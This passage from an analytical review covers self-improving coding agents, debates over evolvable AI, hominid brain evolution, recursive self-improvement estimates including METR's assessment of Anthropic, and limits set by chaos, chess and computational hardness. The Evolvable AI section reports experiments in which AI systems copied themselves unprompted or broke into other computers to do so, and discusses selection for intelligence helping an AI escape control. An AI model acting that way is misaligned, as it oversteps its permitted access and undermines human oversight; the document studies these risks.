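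In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply the same approach to the program that does the improving. They started with a simple coding agent, a language model plus code that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent reads records of its failures, proposes a new feature and rewrites its code to add it. The system tests the new version and stores it in an archive if it can still edit code. Any agent in the archive can be the parent of a later version, but agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen.

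Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents. The system did worse without the archive or when a fixed agent made all the changes. The evolved code also helped other language models. It raised the score from 19% to 59.5% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model.

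The language model itself never changed, which Zhang and colleagues say limits the system. In the month their paper appeared, Anthropic reported that its new Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 70% on SWE-bench with simple hand-written tools. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the Darwin Gödel Machine used a subset of the tasks, but they suggest that a better model can easily improve performance more than two weeks of evolving the code around it. The experiment stopped after 80 rounds without establishing a plateau, so nobody knows how much more a longer run would have improved the system.

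Its successors alter more of the process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well all their descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools during a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites its own procedure for making improvements. The system's accuracy at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 71%, against 63% for a human-designed reviewer program. The starting score exaggerates the gain, because the first agent failed only by answering in the wrong format. A stronger result is that improvement procedures learned on paper review and robotics also helped agents learn to grade mathematics, where the original procedure had achieved almost nothing.

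*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls such systems "fully open-ended". The researchers who built Hyperagents write more cautiously that their results do not yet establish unbounded improvement. Their caution is justified because the tasks and tests were fixed.

| System | What evolves | What counts as success | Who chose that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Self-copying programs | Leaving copies | Nobody, though Ray built the world |
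| Avida | Self-copying programs | Leaving copies, with rewards for logic operations | Researchers |
| POET | Walkers and obstacle courses | Walking well, on courses of suitable difficulty | Researchers |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a stated problem | A score | The user |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Code around a fixed language model | Coding benchmarks | Researchers |
| Hyperagents | That code and the procedure for improving it | Benchmarks in four fields | Researchers |

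Tierra was the only system without a human-chosen goal, and it produced nothing that anyone needed. If the other systems run out of problems, people can give them new ones. Model developers constantly do this by replacing benchmarks that models have mastered with harder ones. Developers and models resemble a coevolving pair, even though neither would count as open-ended on a fixed test. A shortage of problems therefore limits a closed system much more than one that people keep supplying with new problems.

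### Has evolution found a recipe for intelligence?

Pezzulo and Levin argue that evolution has produced a way of building intelligence that scales. They measure intelligence by how far an organism's goals extend in space and time. A bacterium responds to nearby sugar, while a person can work to stabilise food prices over the next century. They attribute the growth in these goals to features such as parts that act independently at every level, bodies that build and rebuild themselves, and constant signalling between the parts.

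In one of their experimental examples, tadpoles can learn to see with eyes grafted onto their tails, although the eyes don't connect directly to the brain. In another, flatworms whose heads dissolve in a barium solution grow new heads that work in barium, by changing the activity of a handful of genes. Neither case required new mutations or selection.

These cases show that bodies can solve unfamiliar problems, but not that the range of problems grows over time. Flatworms have most of the features in the recipe but haven't developed advanced intelligence. Bacteria also regulate themselves and exchange signals, and most have stayed small and simple. The recipe may be necessary for advanced intelligence, but it clearly isn't sufficient. Pezzulo and Levin concede that life doesn't always move towards greater complexity. Gould's random walk could also produce a few lineages with very large goals,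 so their existence doesn't show that the recipe causes goals to grow.

Their claim that current AI largely lacks this flexibility is also too strong, given how quickly GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games. Their argument is stronger for machines that must maintain themselves and choose their own goals, which few AI systems do.

### Evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask what would happen if AI systems began to evolve. In their "breeder" scenarios, people decide which systems are good and control their reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and whatever spreads best becomes common. They expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, as Tierra did. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that such evolution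 could also be much faster than biological evolution, because an AI system can pass on what it has learned and design its own changes instead of waiting for lucky mutations.

Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calling it a case of breeding because people set the benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce. He is right about that system, but Müller and colleagues argue separately that breeding is risky too. Farmers select for milk or grain, which doesn't help a cow or a maize plant escape, but AI developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI escape. Boudry answers that decades of selecting chess programs for strength haven't made them harder to control. Chess programs are a poor comparison, though, because they can't act outside the game.

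In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this behaviour didn't result from evolution. People still provide the electricity and hardware every copy needs.

On whether learning can continue without bound, evidence from digital evolution counts against one part of their argument. Tierra was an ecosystem in their sense, and its evolution stalled. Its successful parasite was little more than half the length of its ancestor, because selection in an ecosystem favors spreading rather than intelligence. An arms race on the internet could last much longer, because the internet is a far richer environment than Tierra's memory and defenders who kept trying to remove self-copying programs would supply new problems. But it might produce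 programs that are merely hard to remove, as rabies is, so the danger is easier to establish than any lasting growth in ability.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Activity statistics could provide part of such a threshold. Researchers could track which variants of an AI agent people copy, which copy themselves, and how long each lasts compared with a shadow model in which survival is random. If variants that nobody had chosen kept lasting longer than the shadow model predicts, breeders would no longer control selection.

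## Human origins and self-improving machines

Evolution simulated on computers tends to stall, and most living lineages show no lasting trend towards greater intelligence. The human lineage is an exception. Human brains grew quickly by evolutionary standards, and people went on to farm, write and build computers. Some researchers take this as evidence that machines able to improve themselves would do so faster and faster. Whether the human case supports that conclusion depends on what caused the human advance and whether the same cause acts on machines.

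### The argument from hominid brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which asks what a mind gains by working on its own ability to think. No machine had done much of this in 2013, so Yudkowsky looked at hominids, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. The argument has roughly four premises:

1. Hominid brains about tripled in size in three million years.
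2. Selection didn't have to push much harder or longer for the later gains than for the earlier ones.
3. Ability rose by more than brain size did.
4. Better brains caused the rise in ability.

If all four are true, the returns on added cognition didn't collapse at any point between Lucy, a hominid fossil from Ethiopia, and modern humans. More intelligent hominids didn't have better mutations, so their intelligence didn't help evolution find further gains, whereas a self-improving machine would use each gain to find more. If steady pressure to improve produced steady gains in hominids, pressure that grows with each gain should produce accelerating gains in machines.

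The first premise holds for our own ancestors, as these rough figures show:

| Years ago | Hominid | Brain volume (cm³) | Technology of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | *Australopithecus afarensis* (Lucy's species) | 450 | At most, simple stone flakes |
| 2 million | Early *Homo* | 650 | Stone flakes |
| 1 million | *Homo erectus* | 950 | Hand axes |
| 300,000 | Early *Homo sapiens* | 1,400 | Flakes struck from prepared stones |
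| 12,000 | *Homo sapiens* | 1,400 | First farms |

The premise doesn't hold for all hominids. It describes one branch, which we notice because we belong to it. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain of around 500 cm³, and *Homo floresiensis*, on the Indonesian island of Flores, had one of about 420 cm³ as recently as 60,000 years ago.

The second premise is much harder to check. Three million years is about 120,000 generations, so brains that tripled in size over that time grew by less than a thousandth of one per cent per generation. Guppy breeders produced a 9% difference in brain size between their lines in two generations. Selection could probably have enlarged hominid brains far faster than it did, so the drawbacks of a large brain must have nearly cancelled the benefits most of the time. We can therefore infer from the pace of growth how benefits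 compared with drawbacks, but little about how hard the next improvement was to find. If cooking made food easier to get, for instance, brains could have grown because they had become easier to fuel, even while each extra neuron added less benefit than the last.

Genetic evidence also indicates that evolution had simple ways to enlarge a brain. Only humans and their close extinct relatives have working copies of NOTCH2NL, a group of genes that arose by duplication three to four million years ago. These genes let the cells that produce cortical neurons multiply for longer. Another gene from the human line, ARHGAP11B, gives marmoset fetuses a larger and more folded cortex when researchers add it to their DNA. But these genes don't show how much the extra neurons improved cognitive ability.

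The timing of human evolution is a problem for the third and fourth premises. Hominids made hand axes for well over a million years with only modest changes, while their brains grew by hundreds of cubic centimetres. Neanderthal brains were at least as large as ours. Most of the achievements that make human ability look out of proportion to human brains, from farming to computers, came in the past 12,000 years, when brains weren't growing.

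Human brains may even have shrunk. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed nearly a thousand skulls in 2021 and concluded that human brains became smaller about 3,000 years ago. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski disputed this in 2022, objecting that more than half of the skulls came from the past century and only 23 from the period of the proposed decline. They found no decline. DeSilva and colleagues still think brains have shrunk since the last ice age, but the date of 3,000 years ago looks doubtful, and smaller bodies could explain part of any decline.

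Yudkowsky could reply that organisation matters more than size. Simon Neubauer and colleagues found in 2018 that the rounded shape of the modern brain emerged only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, long after brain size had stopped increasing. The new shape might reflect better wiring, though skulls do not preserve wiring. Even this later change came too early to explain farms or factories.

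### Learning that accumulates

The rival explanation is that people began to build on what earlier generations had learned. Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that a person on their own isn't especially clever and that most human ability consists of know-how passed down from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-olds and 106 chimpanzees. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning from a demonstration.

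Henrich's 2004 model shows why the number of learners might matter. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck, and a larger group has more chances of a lucky one. The change in average skill per generation is:

Change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of learners, α is how much skill a typical copy loses, and β is how much copies vary. If α is nine times β, the bracketed term for 4,000 people equals 8.87, slightly less than nine, so skill slowly declines. For 40,000 people it equals 11.17, and skill rises by more than 2β every generation, even though individual brains are no better.

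Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its population of perhaps 4,000 stopped making bone tools and gave up fishing. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies and found that larger ones had more kinds of fishing tools. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, while Malekula, with 1,100, had 13. In a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, larger groups of players were better at preserving a complicated design in a computer game.

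Some researchers doubt that population size is the main influence on technology. Tasmanians may have given up fish because seals and shellfish were a better use of their time. Mark Collard and colleagues have found that environmental harshness predicts hunter-gatherers' tools better than population size does. Ten islands are also a small sample, and a population 250 times larger had only about five times as many kinds of tool. The evidence that culture accumulates is much stronger than the evidence for any particular formula for how it does so.

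Chimpanzees don't develop farming even in large groups, so brains matter as well as culture. Each probably made the other more useful. But culture's role removes the main support for the claim that human ability rose out of proportion to cognition. The disproportion may come from many people's learning adding up over thousands of years, which is little evidence of how much one mind gains by becoming slightly better.

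### Pope's bottleneck

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses the cultural explanation to argue against the comparison with machines. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly jump during training, as human abilities did after a long period of slow evolution. Pope argues that the human jump happened because culture removed a bottleneck. Other animals pass on their genes but almost nothing of what they learn during their lives.

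Suppose a brain makes two small updates a second. Over a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion, while selection updates the genome once. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what each person learns, it still accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. This estimate is very rough because it treats one change in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. But even if it were a thousand times too high, culture would still be about a hundred times as fast.

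Machine training has no such waste to recover. Developers put most of a run's computation into one model and keep its parameters, rather than training millions of small models from scratch, deleting what they learned and keeping only a slight change to the design. Pope says that to reproduce the human jump, a developer would have to give an inner learning process billions of times as much optimising power as the process that shapes it.

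One reply is that Pope focuses on the wrong feature of the human case. In a 2025 review of the debate, the researcher Steven Byrnes stresses that people built science and technology without anyone giving them the answers. On this view, the important step is learning autonomously, which AI trained to imitate human text doesn't do well. An AI that acquired this ability could improve quickly, whatever happened in its original training.

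Another possible reply is that models lose much of what they learn. A frozen model may spend hours working out how a piece of software behaves and lose that knowledge when the session ends, while thousands of other copies may be working out the same thing. This mattered less in 2023, when models mostly answered one question at a time. Preserving those lessons would help, but probably by far less than a factor of 100,000. Developers already train on records of their models' work, and they use roughly as much computing power to run models as to develop them.

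Pope's argument against using human evolution to predict a sudden jump is persuasive, but it doesn't show that no jump will happen. Pope says AI could still take off quickly if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out data that would teach them new skills, but expects both to be less abrupt than the human case. AI systems have since begun contributing to AI research, so researchers can measure the effect directly instead of inferring it from human evolution.

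### When ideas get harder to find

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* points out how fast intelligence would have to grow. In one model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may reach human level, but thinks defenders of the singularity hypothesis haven't justified growth like this.

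Thorstad's main reason is that ideas get harder to find. Someone fishing in a pond catches the easy fish first and then waits longer for each of the rest. Adjusted for inflation, drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem and not in whoever works on it. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) uses a similar metaphor for AI agents, which so far mostly pick the low-hanging fruit in AI research.

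Computer chips are the best-known example of declining research productivity. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) found that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but maintaining this pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore halved roughly every ten years.

These figures also support the best reply to Thorstad. An 18-fold increase in effort is about 4.2 doublings. Over the same 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times, a roughly three-millionfold increase, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistors. If better chips had themselves supplied research effort in proportion to their transistor count, effort would have grown far faster than the problem got harder, and progress would have accelerated even though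 every idea was harder to find than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can speed up while each improvement takes more work. Whether it does depends on how steeply the difficulty rises compared with the supply of effort.

Thorstad has four other reasons for doubt. Extraordinary claims need strong evidence, and physical limits such as heat and atomic size will slow progress. Bottlenecks could also slow it. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but doesn't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. And exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

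The last argument depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Neither scale is the right one for intelligence in general, which is a problem both for the claim that intelligence will explode and for the claim that it won't.

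Thorstad's historical example of explosive growth that ended is more telling. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the growth of the world's population. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. It had fitted well because of a feedback loop in which more people produced more food and ideas, which supported more people. The loop broke when families in richer countries chose to have fewer children. Epoch AI now fits hyperbolas, among other curves, to measures of AI capability and tests how well each predicts data it hasn't seen. Such tests can show that growth has sped up, but a good fit can't show that every step in a feedback loop will continue to work.

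### The condition for self-sustaining growth

People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI helping programmers to growth with no human involvement, as METR (2026) complains. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore ask a narrower question. If the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed, would progress still speed up? It would if, when better AI supplies more research effort, research output rises more than in proportion to the improvement that supplied it. They write this as a product of three numbers:

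Return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both grow about threefold a year, so the return is about 1. At that return, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before.

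The third number, about 6.5, comes from how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with computing power. At that value, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The middle number is how much each point raises research productivity, and it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, for growth to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

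At 9% a point, one doubling of efficiency raises research productivity by about 50%. The next doubling needs twice the research, so it takes a third longer. At 20% a point, productivity rises about 2.5-fold and the next doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year:

| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed at 9% a point | Months needed at 20% a point |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
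| 2nd | 16 | 9.7 |
| 3rd | 21 | 7.9 |
| 4th | 28 | 6.4 |
| 10th | 160 | 1.8 |

In the first case, progress slows but has no ceiling. In the second, infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over five years. That is impossible, so one of the three numbers would have to fall before then.

The current loop has a strength of about 0.59 (1 × 0.09 × 6.5), a little over half the threshold. This result is sensitive to estimates of how fast methods improve and research inputs grow. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that methods improve tenfold a year. If research inputs still triple, the return to research is 2.1 and the loop's strength is 1.2, above the threshold. But research inputs may be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that growth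 would lower the return to research.

The loop can also be above the threshold for a while and then fall below it, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose a training run has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part came to need no computing power, the run would still need half as much as before. Some components also have a ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed. AI might also keep getting better at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving much at the rest of the economy's work.

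Experiments are another possible bottleneck, since even a thousand AI researchers can't do much if they have to wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. One version of their model suggested that it could, but a version that allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier suggested that it couldn't.

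### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurements come from inside Anthropic, where METR examined internal data from August to October 2026 for the assessment that ruled out faster growth in training compute. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate of 1.7 left out recent unreleased models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

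METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls this number very uncertain. The number is a judgement, not the result of an experiment comparing teams with and without AI. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom makes advances alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

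Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the increase still implies that researchers' output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

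METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck in methods, data or computing power that would stop progress within the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking much of the assessment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that publishing the details could give others "a road map" for going faster. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the report came out as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But METR takes no payment for its work, and found that Anthropic's own public risk report had understated the acceleration.

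### Why Naam's estimate is lower

Six weeks before METR's report, Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength between 0.1 and 0.2 in the terms used above. Naam refers to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but their figures imply that the loop falls short by a factor of only 1.7.

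Much of the apparent conflict between Naam and METR comes from asking different questions. Naam asks whether progress would keep accelerating if nothing else grew, while METR asked how much faster Anthropic is moving while its staff and computing power are growing too. A loop well below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. In the same model, if the other inputs grow steadily, a loop of strength S eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − S). A loop of strength 0.59 would therefore make progress 2.4 times as fast without causing an explosion.

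METR's central estimate suggests a loop at least twice as strong as Naam's, though METR's range is wide enough to include his. Naam's strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would speed progress up by only 11% to 25%. If Anthropic's pace rose 1.9-fold, as in METR's central estimate, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold, which implies a strength of roughly 0.4. At the bottom of METR's range, a 1.3-fold rise, the same calculation gives 0.19, which agrees with Naam. These figures are only a rough guide, because they treat the index as a measure of research progress and assume that the loop has had time to take full effect.

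In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, written after METR's report, Naam cites the 1.9-fold figure but doubts that it shows much about AI improving itself. Part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they don't settle how much AI contributed. METR's finding rules out only one of those inputs, faster growth in training compute, so a company could still have sped up by hiring more people or running more experiments. METR also says that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison.

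Naam also distrusts benchmarks as a measure of research ability. Data from inside the companies suggest that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths projected from the capability index are 41 and 33 times as long. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own correction for faulty or ambiguous tasks. If capability on real research rises more slowly than the index, each point on the index adds less research effort than it seems to. But AI can also help researchers without completing long tasks unaided. Most of the speedup METR describes came from people using AI as an assistant, and AI can save a researcher a lot of time by doing short tasks.

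The loop's strength probably isn't constant, either. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect of each capability point has been increasing lately, so even a correct estimate for September could soon be out of date. A direct test would be a year in which a company's staff and computing power stayed constant. If its models still improved faster and faster, the loop would be sustaining itself. No leading company has had such a year, because all of them have been adding researchers and chips as quickly as they can.

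## Ceilings set by the task

Some limits come from the task itself and apply to every learner, even a machine that improves itself ever faster. For example, light comes in indivisible units called photons, so no detector, evolved or engineered, can respond to less than one. The human eye has reached this limit. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne found that people sitting in the dark can see a flash when the retina absorbs only about 5 to 14 photons. In 2016 Jonathan Tinsley and colleagues reported that people do slightly better than chance at detecting a single photon.

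Photons also arrive at random. A surface that sends 100 photons to the eye on average will often send 90 or 110, because the typical variation is the square root of the average. Seeing a 1% difference in brightness therefore takes around 10,000 photons. This limit passes the transfer test, since the same randomness affects a camera. But it restricts only what a learner can find out from a given amount of light, and a larger instrument can collect more. A telescope mirror ten metres wide collects about two million times as much light as a pupil in the dark.

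### Perfect play in chess

The rules of chess limit how well any player can do. If both sides play perfectly, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and computers have worked out which for all positions with up to seven pieces. The full game has far too many positions to check, but results between strong programs suggest that the starting position is a draw. If so, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent that never makes a losing mistake.

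Chess programs can keep finding better moves with almost no effect on their results against each other, because the top programs are now so strong that nearly all their games from the normal starting position end in draws. In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had won 155, lost 6 and drawn 839 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program. Counting a draw as half a win, AlphaZero scored 57.45%, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 52 points. A program that wins 2% of its games and draws the rest leads by only 7 points, and one that wins 0.2% leads by less than 1.

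To avoid these draws, tournament organisers start games from lopsided positions and have each program play both sides. A program's extra strength also shows against weaker opponents. A version of the program Leela has beaten grandmasters in fast games after giving up a knight, which would probably lose against perfect play. Nobody knows how large a handicap a program could overcome. The draws are evidence of a ceiling in one kind of contest, but programs can still improve in others.

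### Chaos and the two-week forecast

Weather forecasts go wrong because small errors grow. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that errors in the position and strength of a storm system tend to double about every three days. If nothing else mattered, halving the error in the starting conditions would always add about three days of useful forecast, so returns would diminish but there would be no ceiling on how far ahead we could forecast.

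The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there is one. Errors in single clouds double faster than errors in storm systems, errors in the eddies inside clouds double faster still, and all of them spread to larger scales. In Palmer's example, a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes, treats the air in each box as uniform, and forecasts storms well for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes confines the error to smaller scales, but errors there grow twice as fast, so the forecast gains only three and a half days. The next halving gains half as much again:

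| Number of halvings | Days of useful forecast if errors always double in three days | Days on Lorenz's argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 12.25 |
| 5 | 22 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 37 | 13.99 |
| unlimited | no limit | 14 |

These numbers are only illustrative. The familiar two-week limit comes from a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, in whose early model errors doubled every five days. More recent simulations give limits from 15 days to a little over 20. When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion imply such a ceiling. OpenAI's models have since solved a famous related problem, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, but the solution doesn't establish how many days ahead forecasters can forecast the weather.

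The boldest challenge to the limit comes from machine learning. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, a neural network trained on past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, used backpropagation to adjust the starting conditions, and repeated. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. When they tuned a smaller set of starting conditions against 32 days of weather, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

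The tuning used the weather the model was supposed to predict, so these weren't real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that such starting conditions exist, and leave open whether anyone can find those conditions in advance. Some of the improvement came from compensating for GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a different network, its four-day error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

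In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), the same researchers kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast's parameters. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so a good fit to known weather doesn't show whether the starting conditions or the model had been wrong. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it helped each of the two networks. This narrowed the gap between the networks' improvements from 64% to 10%. Changes that pass this test are more likely to be real corrections to the weather record.

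There is another reason to be careful about using these networks to measure how predictable the real atmosphere is. When researchers make the starting error a thousand times smaller, it grows explosively in a physics-based model, as Lorenz expected, but not in Pangu-Weather. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues trace the difference to training data that leave out small, fast motions (*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, 2026). They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Tiny errors did grow rapidly in the 1-hour version, and its forecasts stayed useful for 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version.

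The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, and each step could add an error. But when Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a similar test on a simplified mathematical atmosphere, short steps alone didn't produce the effect if the training data lacked small-scale motions. The networks apparently forecast well partly because they learn the average influence of these motions without following each one.

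A limit calculated for one method may not apply to another. By one estimate, forecasting the weather from past data alone would take 10^30 years of records, but today's networks do it with about 40. That estimate was for a method that searches the record for a day almost identical to today. Networks instead learn a rule that works even on days unlike any in the record.

Lorenz's limit, if it holds, applies only to the details of a particular day's weather. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a network to predict only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. The network matched the leading European physics-based system overall and beat it on several measures five to six weeks ahead. A farmer could use such a forecast to prepare for a dry month, though it wouldn't show which afternoons will be dry.

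### Problems that stay hard for any efficient method

Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers an efficient method can check, given the right evidence. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for everything in NP. If P differs from NP, as most experts believe, no NP-hard problem can be solved efficiently.

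An almost perfect answer is often good enough. Suppose a school wants to split its pupils into two classes so as to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. Tossing a coin for each pupil separates half the pairs on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an efficient method that achieves, on average, at least 87.8% of the best possible result. Subhash Khot and colleagues later showed that improving on this guarantee is NP-hard if Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is true.

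The conjecture is about puzzles in which a player gives each point in a network one of several colours. Each link has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because choosing one colour settles the rest. But when a few rules must fail, the puzzle is hard according to the conjecture. With enough colours, it would be NP-hard even to tell a puzzle where 99% of the rules can hold from one where only 1% can.

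On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the conjecture, as Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). So no efficient method can promise every school 880 pairs out of a possible 1,000 unless P equals NP. It makes no difference whether the method runs in a brain, a population of bacteria or a neural network. (For methods that use chance or quantum computers, the argument needs slightly stronger assumptions.)

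For other problems, even poor approximations are hard to find. One example is finding the point in a regular grid, in hundreds of dimensions, that is closest to a target lying somewhere between the grid points. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson lists several AI results, including a proof that this problem remains hard even if the answer may be many times farther from the target than the closest point is, by a factor that grows with the number of dimensions. Yuen (2026) points out in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the result doesn't depend on anything like the Unique Games Conjecture.

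These barriers apply to guarantees that must hold in every case, including cases an opponent designs to be difficult. Real cases are often much easier. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of points is NP-hard, but in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the provably shortest trip through 85,900 points from a chip design. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is also NP-hard in simplified models, yet many real proteins fold in well under a second, probably because selection has removed those that don't fold reliably. A learner that faces only naturally occurring cases can therefore do far better than the worst case suggests. However, some problems seem to be hard even in typical cases, and modern encryption depends on them.

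### Protein models that get worse as they grow

A language model seems well suited to predicting what a mutation does to a protein, because a protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. A protein language model learns from millions of natural chains, often by predicting hidden amino acids. To judge a mutation, researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the new amino acid and the original one. They then compare the model's ranking of mutations with the ranking from laboratory measurements, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

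As these models grow, they get better at guessing amino acids. Their predictions about mutations stop improving and then get worse, as Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, show for several families:

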